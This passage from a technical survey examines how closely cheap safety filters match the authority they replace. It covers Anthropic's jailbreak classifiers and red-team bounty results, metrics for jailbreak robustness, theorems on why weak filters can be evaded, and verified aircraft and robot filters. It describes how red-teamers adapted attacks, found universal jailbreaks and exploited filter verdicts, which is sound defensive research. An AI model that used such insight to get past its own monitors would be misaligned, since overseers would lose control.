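$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

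With $\tau = 1$, as in the experiments, a position with score 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with score −3, so the harmless start of a harmful exchange has little effect. In a harmless exchange, the most confident false alarm gets the most weight, which is appropriate because a single alarm stops the reply.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them helps because they make fairly different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

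Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which records a filter's verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. The false-block rate may be lower than 0.05%, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been real violations. The system used about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier.

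Red-teamers received eight target questions and tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. A finding counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries, red-teamers made one high-risk finding against the final system, after 30 hours of work. None of them got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

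### Comparing the red-team results

The natural way to compare the four systems is by findings per query. If findings occurred independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the number $K$ in $N$ queries would follow a Poisson distribution:

$$P(K \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda N}(\lambda N)^i}{i!}.$$

The table gives exact 95% intervals, on the same principle as the binomial ones, along with each system's refusal rate on real traffic.

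| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries (95% interval) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0.050% |

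The final system has the lowest rate, but these counts can't show that it is more robust than the two before it. If its true rate were the same as the two-stage cascade's 8.8 per million, red-teamers would still have made at most one finding about 48% of the time. With one finding, bringing the 95% upper bound on its rate below 8.8 per million would take about 540,000 queries. The final system also refuses more traffic than either of those two, so a stricter threshold could explain some of any difference. Moderate evidence suggests that the three newer systems together are better than the oldest. If all four had the same rate, 13 or more of the 21 findings would come from the oldest system about 4% of the time.

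These intervals should be even wider, because red-team queries aren't independent trials. Red-teamers sent the final system about 114 queries per hour of work, or one every 32 seconds. Most of these must have been small variations on earlier attempts, and the attackers learned something from each refusal. Findings also come in groups when one good idea leads to several attacks. If the 13 findings against the oldest system came from only five ideas, the interval for new ideas would be 2.3 to 16.8 per million queries, which overlaps even more with the other intervals.

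The campaigns also differed. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria, and stopped charging queries against a fixed credit. Free queries encourage red-teamers to send more per idea, which lowers the rate without making the filter better. Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that got answers to fewer questions, so red-teamers may have put less work into partial successes, even though getting six or seven answers still counted as a high-risk finding.

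The choice of attackers may matter most. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage cascade. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A count of zero is therefore evidence about the attackers who took part and the tools they used.

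### What to report besides an agreement rate

A team testing how well a filter resists attack needs to report at least how much effort the first successful attack took, how broadly it worked and how harmful the resulting output still was. It also needs to report what the attackers knew and whether they adapted to the filter's responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting such quantities separately, because a single success rate combines how fully the model complied, how severe the harm was and how much effort the attack took. The table compares Anthropic's test of its final system with the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues.

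| | Constitutional Classifiers++ | AI Security Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to first failure | 30 hours for a partial failure; no complete one in 1,736 hours | About $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro; none found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Breadth | More than five of eight questions | At least 75% of 72 requests in a field |
| Harm retained | At least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer | At least half of a list of harmful details |
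| Attackers' knowledge | Sample questions and grading criteria | Mostly public techniques |
| Adaptation | People revised attacks after each response | Fixed attacks only |

Ideally, a test should report effort as a curve that shows how many attacks succeed at each budget. Suppose one filter has an independent 1% chance of passing any harmful request on each attempt. Another always passes 1% of harmful requests and always blocks the rest, however often someone repeats them. Both let through 1% of harmful requests on the first attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, the first filter has let through 63% of them, and the second still only 1%.

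Different measures of search effort can also rank systems differently. In Anthropic's tests, the final system had the longest time to a first high-risk finding, at 30 hours. But the two-stage cascade did slightly better on average time, at 33 hours.

If nobody finds a failure, the team can report only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. Timm and colleagues do this for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using the cost of their search. The limit applies to attackers who use the same toolkit and doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the target.

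The number of universal jailbreaks should be reported for every field, because a total can hide an improvement in one field, and a result in one field may not hold in the others. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number that the expert found in biology fell from 10 to zero, while the numbers in the other four fields stayed about the same or rose.

Harm retained matters because some attacks make the model much less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker might get past the filter with either one and still get poor help from the model. But the second attack reduced accuracy less than the first, which suggests that attackers could find others that reduce it even less.

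Measurements of retained harm also contain errors. Timm and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, and checked its grades against human labels on 600 answers. The model missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones as successful. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold. The leaderboard therefore probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, and a count of zero does not show that there are none.

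An attacker may see only the filter's verdict, or may also know its scores, written policy or weights. Even the verdict alone helps an attacker, as Anthropic found when it tried self-assessment as a real-time block. A report of the test should therefore state what the attackers could see and how many attempts they had. Preferably, the test should give them at least as much information and as many attempts as real attackers will have.

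For a similar reason, the attackers in a test need to be able to adapt to the filter. Replaying recorded attacks, as in the Iris Cyber Probe study, or using a fixed set of red-team prompts, as in the Gemini probe study, takes few resources and lets a team compare versions of a filter on identical inputs. But a filter can be trained to stop every recorded attack and still fail against someone who modifies the attacks it now blocks. The attackers also need to test the whole deployed system, because Anthropic found that bugs in the software around a classifier could let attacks through however good the classifier was.

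These figures don't measure fidelity until someone shows the successful attacks to the authority. If the authority would have passed them too, the filter has copied a weakness instead of adding one. The team should also run the same search against the authority itself, since attacks can fool a large model or a tired reviewer too. Cunningham and colleagues compared their four systems with one another, but not with the larger classifier that supplied the probe's labels. Their results show how robust the system is, but not how much robustness it lost by using a probe that takes little compute.

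Effort can also be used to estimate risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this with a simulation based on the number of attempts, how long people persist, the chance of success over time with and without safeguards, and the expected damage from each success. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success with the safeguards and 10% without. The safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from ten to one. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak halfway through the year and nobody fixes it, the expected number rises to about 5.5, so most of the risk in this example comes from the jailbreak staying usable.

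### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Some researchers argue that no amount of testing and repair can make a low-compute filter safe against attack. Two kinds of theorem are relevant to this claim, and they have different implications for fidelity.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any text of any length. They prove that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always reaches the right verdict. Policies about what a program will do when someone runs it are generally undecidable, and every filter for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many outputs. The theorem doesn't establish how often those outputs occur, so average error could still be tiny. It also doesn't limit how closely a filter can match an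 authority that is itself a model, because that model is an algorithm that produces the required verdicts.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a faster algorithm can't always produce the same verdicts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that make the model produce harmful output, yet no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Roughly, the difference between the prompts depends on a computation that the model has time to do and the filter doesn't.

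The proof assumes that some mathematical puzzles take a minimum number of steps to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe this but haven't proved it. The proof also requires the filter to pass innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block everything, and assumes the filter can't see the model's weights or internal workings. A second theorem covers output filters, even filters that run longer than the model. It applies when the harm depends on consequences that would take the filter too long to work out.

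Even descriptions of the same work disagree about how much this implies for real systems. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents it as a result about any filter-based system, including future ones. Marinov and Fitzgerald's notes from a lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors, give a much narrower reading. The theorem shows that for any honest model, someone could build a malicious version that defeats the filter, but not that a particular, honestly trained model is open to such an attack.

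In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to filter a model it cannot inspect. Such a filter would have to work for every possible model, so one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. They also argue that real models sometimes behave in unexpected ways that resemble their construction. In their experiments, two small open filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Those rates show that the two filters are weak, but another filter of the same size might block many more of the prompts.

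The narrower reading seems right for a company that trained its own model and has no reason to suspect tampering. The reply matters more for a regulator or customer who can't inspect the model. In both cases, the theorem is a good reason not to infer security from a high agreement rate when the filter has far less computing power than the authority.

A probe doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions, because it reads the guarded model's activations and so uses computation the model has already done. The impossibility proof therefore doesn't rule out a probe catching what an outside filter would miss, though this isn't guaranteed. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but attackers might still fool one. Putting a powerful filter behind a weak one that reads only the text doesn't avoid the problem, because the weak one's misses remain.

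Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a defence by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that uses escalation and works for any input, including one chosen by an attacker. Applied to a filter, the defence tests each new item on every rule in some limited class that agrees with all the reference verdicts in the training data. If these rules all give the same verdict, the filter uses it. Otherwise, the filter escalates the item. If the authority's own rule is in the class, any verdict the filter gives must match the authority's. With enough training data, the filter also rarely escalates ordinary items.

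Choosing the class is difficult. A small class probably doesn't contain the rule that a panel of experts or a large language model follows. A class as flexible as large neural networks might contain it, but would also contain rules that fit all the training data and give different answers on almost any new message, so the filter would escalate nearly everything.

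## Guarantees that hold on every input

Goldwasser's defence guarantees agreement with the authority on every input the filter decides, but only if the authority's rule belongs to a known class. When the authority is a mathematical object, such as a formula, a table or a finite list, engineers can sometimes prove stronger guarantees. Each of these guarantees means more false blocks, more memory use or more computing time.

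### A margin around the threshold

Suppose the authority computes a number $V(x)$ for each input $x$ and passes the input exactly when $V(x) \ge 0$. The filter has learned an approximation $W$, and someone has shown that $|W(x) - V(x)| \le e$ for every $x$. If the filter passes everything with $W(x) \ge 0$, it can still make false passes, because $V(x)$ might be as low as $-e$. If it passes only when $W(x) \ge e$, then for everything it passes

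$$V(x) \ge W(x) - e \ge 0,$$

so it makes no false passes at all. In return, it blocks some inputs that the authority would pass. Whenever $V(x) \ge 2e$, we have $W(x) \ge V(x) - e \ge e$ and the filter passes the input, so false blocks can occur only where $0 \le V(x) < 2e$.

For example, let $V$ be the clearance in centimetres that a robot can still keep from an obstacle, and let $e$ be 5. The filter then never allows a move that leads to a collision, but it may stop moves with up to 10 centimetres to spare. If 3% of moves have that little clearance, the filter wrongly stops at most 3% of all moves. In a warehouse with narrow aisles, the share might be 40%, and a filter with the same guarantee could make the robot nearly useless.

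Escalation also removes the false blocks. The filter passes an input if its estimate of $V$ is at least $e$, blocks it if the estimate is below $-e$, and otherwise sends it to the authority. Every verdict then matches the authority's, and only inputs with $V$ between $-2e$ and $2e$ are ever escalated. Suwandi's guarantee about when an agent defers to its mentor relies on the same reasoning.

$e$ is hard to find because it has to hold at every input. An average error is not enough. If $W$ is off by 0.01 on average, up to 10% of inputs could have errors of 0.1 or more, and all of those could be false passes. A controller that picks the action with the highest $W$ makes this worse, because it tends to head for states that $W$ wrongly rates as safe.

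### Learned reachability filters

In robotics, $V$ often comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for working out which states make a future failure unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, define it by

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\ell(s)$ measures how far state $s$ is from failure now, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. $V$ is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. A car two metres from a wall has $\ell = 2$. If even the hardest braking would carry it half a metre into the wall, $V = -0.5$, and a filter should have intervened earlier.

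A computer can solve this equation on a grid when there are only a few variables. At 100 values per variable, three variables need a million grid points and seven need 100 trillion. Nakamura and colleagues' robots work from camera images, which a neural network condenses into 544 numbers in the smallest of their experiments, far too many for a grid. The researchers instead train another network to approximate $V$ by trial and error inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will follow each action. They also want to prevent failures that nobody can write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag, so they train a classifier on labelled images to supply $\ell$.

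Nakamura and colleagues measured how close this comes to the exact answer on a simulated car with only three variables, for which a grid solution exists. The learned filter saw only images and the car's heading. It wrongly rated 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. Since 22% of the states were unsafe, its miss rate was about 1.4% and its false-block rate was 2.7%. A second network, which received the car's true position and the true $\ell$, had a miss rate of 5%, so perfect information didn't remove the errors. The researchers also started the car from 250 states in which the exact controller can avoid a crash. The image-based controller avoided a crash from 240 of them, and the second network's controller did so from 246.

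These results are good, but they are averages over states and don't supply an $e$. Practitioners often raise the threshold above zero to allow for numerical errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues raised theirs to 0.4 in a simulated block-lifting task and 0.3 on a real robot arm, but without a bound on the error, nobody can say whether such a margin is wide enough. In the simulated task, the robot still knocked over a neighbouring block in 20% of trials with the filter, compared with 36% without it. On the real arm, a badly trained policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it.

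They note that even a perfect solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. When they omitted right turns from the training data, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That error was cautious, but a world model trained without data from slippery floors could easily cause the filter to rate unsafe states as safe.

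Theory offers one route to $e$. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, prove that their training rule is a contraction in the exact setting, which means that each update brings any two candidate value functions closer by a fixed factor $k < 1$. It follows that if one more update would change $W$ by at most $\delta$ at every state, then $W$ is within

$$\frac{\delta}{1-k}$$

of the function at which the rule settles. By the end of their training $k$ is about 0.9999, so this bound is $10{,}000\,\delta$. To get $e = 0.05$, on a scale where the safety signal is at most 1, the update must change $W$ by no more than 0.000005 at any state, and someone would have to prove that for all states. The rule also holds another learned quantity fixed, so the function it settles on need not be exactly $V$. Kim and Kim compare their trained network with the exact solution by plotting both for a simple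 system, a point that moves along a line. The two agree well, but they give no bound on the error that remains.

Training a filter on labels from a provably safe set doesn't guarantee safety on every input either. In *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (2024), Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues start with a set of states in which a system can provably remain. They label control inputs by whether they take the system out of that set, and train a network on the labels with a heavier penalty for passing an unsafe input than for blocking a safe one. They also prove a condition under which such a filter is safe, but the network would have to meet it at every point on the set's boundary, and training only reduces the weighted error on sampled states.

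### ACAS Xu

The most thoroughly studied replacement of an exact authority is the one for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its authority is a precomputed table. Seven variables describe an encounter: the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each of 120 million combinations, the table scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the best score. The authority therefore has five possible verdicts instead of two, and any difference in the advice is a disagreement.

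Even after its designers thinned it by a factor of 180, the table takes up over 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a 2.4 MB neural network to replace it. The network's best advice differed from the table's in 2.07% of the entries, or about 2.5 million. Where the table's best advice was a turn, the network gave different advice 6% to 10% of the time. The researchers also tried combining similar parts of the table, which changed the best advice in only 0.34% of entries but still needed 813 MB.

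In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table it had copied, with 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.55, so their disagreements did no harm on average. The network varies smoothly where the table jumps from one grid point to the next, and it sometimes gives a warning earlier.

Running a single network took about 50 times as long as looking up the table, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced it with 45 small ones, each for one combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. The first set had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for an updated table. Two changes to the training lowered the rate to 1.45. They warned that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every state. Julian and Kochenderfer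 (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, also point out that any simulation tests only finitely many encounters.

### Proving properties with Reluplex

A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a proof method for networks of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input in a region leads to a forbidden output. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to $2^{300}$ cases to check. Reluplex saves work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. If it finds no violating input, none exists in the region.

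Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, each on between one and 45 of the networks. Six held on every network tested. Two of those six, each tested on 42 networks, require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with the intruder directly ahead. A seventh property held on 41 networks, but the test ran out of time on the other four. The test of an eighth ran out of time on the only network tried.

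The other two failed. One was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, which the team later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The other failure was a real discrepancy with the table. After a weak left turn, with a large vertical separation, one network could give advice other than "clear of conflict" or another weak left. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

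The proofs were slow, and one property took 50 hours on a single network. Katz and colleagues show that the general problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on all large networks. The proofs also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which introduces small rounding errors, so the results fall slightly short of strict proof.

A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give different advice from the table on millions of entries.

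### Keeping part of the table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues kept the table wherever they couldn't prove that the network matched it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method divides the possible encounters into boxes along the table's grid lines. Proof tools then check whether all the advice the network can give within a box is consistent with the table. If they can't confirm this, the system stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, the system looks for a stored entry first and runs the network only if there is none.

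The combined system is then guaranteed to agree with the table everywhere the proof covered. The proof covered 304,000 boxes, all with the aircraft already at the same altitude and flying at one fixed pair of speeds. The two best networks matched the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and the stored entries took up only 162 kB and 39 kB. The networks themselves took up 122 MB and 218 MB. The first is close to the 120 MB that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen had thought small enough for older aircraft computers, and the second exceeds it.

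Christensen and colleagues use a simpler check on two smaller, open-source relatives of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They run the networks on every grid point, about 2.2 million for turns and 36 million for climbs and descents, and store the right answer wherever a network is wrong. The result matches the original table at every grid point, though a less accurate network needs a larger table of exceptions. Because the team knows all the inputs in advance, it trains and tests on the same data and wants the network to memorise that data. In the best designs, the networks get at least 97% of the points right. The whole replacement, including the exceptions, is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

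A real encounter nearly always falls between grid points, where this check proves nothing. Rounding each measurement to the nearest grid point before running the network would extend the guarantee to these encounters, and it would also match the original system, which looks up the nearest entry. But ACAS Xu also allows for uncertain sensors by averaging scores over several states the aircraft might be in. Christensen and colleagues get their best results from networks that learn only which advice is best, not the scores. Such a network can match the table in every state and still disagree with it once the system combines states. Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, left scores 0.6 and right 0.5, and in the other, left scores 0.1 and right 0.9. The table's averages favour right, by 0.7 to 0.35, while a network that reports only the winner in each state has a tie.

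### Collisions in the closed loop

Whether the aircraft collide depends on a whole sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in response. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop of advice and movement for the 45 networks under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

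Bak and Tran's method works backwards from every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. It finds the states that could have led there one second earlier, given the advice the networks would have issued, and repeats this step from each of those states. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, then a complete encounter exists that ends in a near-collision. To keep the number of cases finite, the method rounds positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. Bak and Tran then replay any failure on the original networks without rounding.

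They usually found a failure within a minute. In one failure, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump caused many of the errors in their networks for turns.

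Random simulation rarely finds such cases. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, 1.5 million simulations found an average of 0.07 failures, so most batches of that size would have found none. Across 150 million of these simulations, no failure occurred with the aircraft using the system flying faster than 343 feet per second, while Bak and Tran's method found a failure at 964 feet per second.

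Bak and Tran also proved safety under narrower conditions, showing that no encounter led to a near-collision when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and applies to the networks with rounded inputs, not to the originals. They searched for failures of the networks, not the table, so their results don't show which of the near-collisions they found would have been avoided by the table. Some may come from the compression and others from the table's own policy.

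| Work | Inputs covered | What holds there | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Every input in chosen regions | Selected properties of the advice | Agreement with the table |
| Damour and colleagues | Every position and heading in the table's range, at one pair of speeds and equal altitude | Advice consistent with the table | Other speeds and altitudes |
| Christensen and colleagues | Every grid point of two simplified systems | Same advice as the table | Points between, and the full-size systems |
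| Bak and Tran | Every encounter at high own speed, with rounded inputs | No near-collision under ideal conditions | Unrounded inputs, sensor noise, turning intruders |

### A backup for the classifier's misses

These hybrids store exceptions much as a learned Bloom filter does in database software. An ordinary Bloom filter compactly records which items belong to a set. It never reports a member as absent, but it reports a small, adjustable share of non-members as present. A learned Bloom filter first uses a classifier to predict whether an item belongs. The builder runs the classifier on every member and puts those it misses into a small ordinary Bloom filter as a backup. The system reports an item as present if either the classifier or the backup does, so it can't miss a member.

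Suppose a platform has a list of 1,000,000 web addresses that it must always block. An ordinary Bloom filter that wrongly blocks 1% of other addresses needs about 1.2 MB. Now suppose a classifier of 0.2 MB recognises 600,000 of the listed addresses and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary ones. The backup has to store the other 400,000. If it also has a false-block rate of 0.5%, it takes up about 0.55 MB. The total is 0.75 MB, and the overall false-block rate is

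$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.005 \approx 1.0\%.$$

The platform has saved over a third of the memory and still blocks every listed address.

The 1.0% is a much weaker guarantee than the ordinary filter's 1%, as the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher pointed out in a 2018 analysis of these structures. An ordinary Bloom filter scatters items at random, so its rate doesn't depend on which addresses people look up, provided they choose the addresses without knowing how the filter scatters them. The classifier's 0.5% comes from a test set and may not hold for other lookups. If a popular new site uses addresses that resemble the listed ones and the classifier flags 10% of lookups, the overall rate rises to about 10.5%, and the backup can't reduce it.

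A content filter could use the same design. The platform would store a fingerprint of every confirmed violation that the filter misses and block every exact copy from then on. This guarantee would not cover new violations, or a stored violation with even one character changed, because the change would give it a different fingerprint.

### Certified robustness around tested inputs

Katz and colleagues also tried to prove that one ACAS Xu network is robust around five input points, meaning that its advice stays the same for all nearby inputs. At one point they found a change of size 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of 0.025 or less could. At three others they proved that the advice was stable up to 0.1, the largest change they tried. One of those proofs took four hours, while the proof for changes up to 0.01 at the same point took six seconds.

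If a filter matches the authority on an item and its verdict is certified to stay the same for all neighbours, the two agree throughout the neighbourhood only if the authority's verdict is constant there too. Suppose a policy allows safety warnings, the filter allows "Do not mix bleach with ammonia," and its verdict is certified not to change when any one word is deleted. Deleting "not" turns the warning into dangerous advice, which the authority might well block. The certificate would then prove a disagreement, because the filter would still allow the edited sentence.

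For a text filter, the main problem is choosing the neighbourhood. A linear probe is easy to certify against small changes in the activations. If its score is 3 above the threshold and its weights have length 2, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the verdict. But an attacker changes the text, and a one-word edit may cause a large change in the guarded model's activations. Certifying a filter against text edits therefore requires analysing the whole model. A 20-word message with five possible substitutes for each word has $6^{20}$ versions, or about 4 million billion. Proof tools can bound the score for all of them at once, but the bounds tend to get looser with every layer of the network.

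Some narrower guarantees work with a filter of any size. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, protects against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. To cover additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, it runs the filter on the full message and again with the last 1, 2, and so on up to 20 tokens removed. It blocks the message if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of those versions is the original request, so erase-and-check blocks the message whenever the filter flags that request on its own.

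This combines well with sampling. If a filter with fixed verdicts catches all of 299 randomly chosen violations, the usual 1% bound on its miss rate still holds after an attacker adds the worst possible ending of that length. The method needs 21 runs per message, and each run can raise a false alarm, so a false-block rate of 0.1% per version could reach 2.1% per message. Covering insertions anywhere takes far more runs. For three inserted tokens in a message of 100, the filter would have to check 166,751 versions. None of these checks help against an attacker who rewords the request.

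### What a policy in prose rules out

All of these guarantees require an exact statement of what the authority would do. The margin requires a $V$, but OpenAI's sample spam policy doesn't assign a number to how vague a claim of benefit is. A team could use a judge's score as $V$, but the bound would then apply to the judge, not the policy. Even that bound would require a proof covering every input to a model with billions of parameters, while Reluplex took hours or days on networks with 300 units.

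Keeping a table of exceptions requires listing every input, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ messages of up to 20 tokens. In ACAS Xu, local proofs about boxes combine into a proof for the whole input range because the boxes fill it. Certified neighbourhoods around a few thousand tested messages leave nearly all other messages uncovered.

Ordinary code can still enforce some parts of a policy exactly, without a learned filter. Examples are a limit on message length, a list of forbidden recipients and a rule against writing outside one folder. The guarantee covers only what the code inspects. A rule that blocks a delete command by name doesn't stop a script from deleting the same files, unless the operating system restricts deletion of the files themselves.

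A team can also separate the facts in a policy from the logic that combines them, as Song and colleagues did for their image test. Twelve facts that can each be yes, no or unknown have 531,441 combinations, few enough for a computer to check a learned or hand-written decision rule against the formal policy on every one. The models may still get the facts wrong. If they get each of the twelve wrong on at most 0.1% of items, the final verdict is wrong on at most 1.2%, provided the formal rules capture the policy. The team has to estimate the error rate for each fact from labelled samples of the traffic.

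## Checking agreement after deployment

A labelled sample reflects the traffic, the policy and the guarded model as they were when the team collected it. All three change after release, so the team has to keep measuring agreement. Teams usually run the filter silently beside the authority first, then release it, audit a random share of the traffic it passes, set alarms, repair the filter when agreement falls, and retest it whenever something it depends on changes.

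### The silent run and the release

In a silent run, the filter records its verdicts on live traffic while the authority still makes every decision. The team therefore gets the authority's verdict on every item, including those the filter would have passed. After release, getting the authority's verdicts on passed items requires extra review.

*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest ran a new filter for low-quality posts silently beside the older module for three weeks. The filter receives only the posts that cheaper models can't settle, and passes them or sends them to human reviewers. It passed 42% of these posts without review, compared with 20% for the old module, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower. That rate leaves out any low-quality posts that the cheaper models had already passed. After release, reviewers' productivity rose by 26% and operating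 costs fell by 16%.

A service that receives 100,000 items a day at a base rate of 0.1% will get about 300 violations in three days, which is enough for a first bound on the miss rate. A longer run is worthwhile because three days may not include a weekend or a scam campaign. Cunningham and colleagues ran Constitutional Classifiers++ silently for a month.

A silent run can't show how people react to being blocked, because the filter doesn't block anyone. It therefore makes sense to release the filter to a small random share of accounts first, with the authority ready to take over again.

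### Auditing what the filter passes

The block rate, the easiest figure to watch after release, can stay level while the filter misses most violations. Suppose a filter receives a million items a day and blocks 900 of the 1,000 violations, along with 9,990 harmless items. A new scam then adds 2,000 messages, and the filter passes all of them. The miss rate rises from 10% to 70%, while the block rate falls only from 1.089% to 1.087%.

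User reports are an unreliable measure of how much violating content people see. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the share of views that went to violating posts on Pinterest. Some people seek out violating content and so don't report it.

The team therefore has to label a random sample of passed traffic. Pinterest's system labels roughly 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day in each policy area, using a judge that is separate from the models that enforce the policy. It compares weekly averages and alerts an employee when the change is larger than sampling noise would normally explain. If $h$ is the margin of error for one day and $\theta$ the usual share of violating views, the smallest relative change that the system will detect 80% of the time is about

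$$0.76\,\frac{h}{\theta}.$$

With a share of 0.100% and a daily margin of 0.008 percentage points, the system would usually detect a relative rise of about 6%, to 0.106%. The formula assumes that daily errors are independent, but Dobi and colleagues found that much of the daily variation came from the judge's handling of unclear cases and from changes in topic. A larger sample doesn't reduce this variation. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit on the share of views.

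Labels from audits need more weight than labels from escalations, as in a stratified sample, because each audited item represents many passed items. PinSieve therefore records how each label was obtained and how likely the item was to be audited.

### How blocking changes later audits

Blocking also changes the traffic. Suppose 90% of violations use wording that the filter always catches and 10% use wording that it always misses. In the silent run, the miss rate is 10%. If the people whose messages are blocked after release give up and the others carry on, the miss rate rises to 100%, even though the filter is the same and no more violations get through than before. If the blocked people instead switch to the wording that the filter misses, the miss rate also rises to 100%, but ten times as many violations get through. The team can tell these cases apart only if it tracks how many violations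 get through as well as the miss rate.

When a filter blocks an action, such as deleting a folder, nobody sees whether that action would have done any harm. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses a similar problem with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases that person. Training only on cases with known outcomes can push a model towards the wrong goal. For a filter of actions, a partial remedy is to send a random sample of blocked actions to the authority or run them in a sandbox.

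### Regime-Conditional Verification

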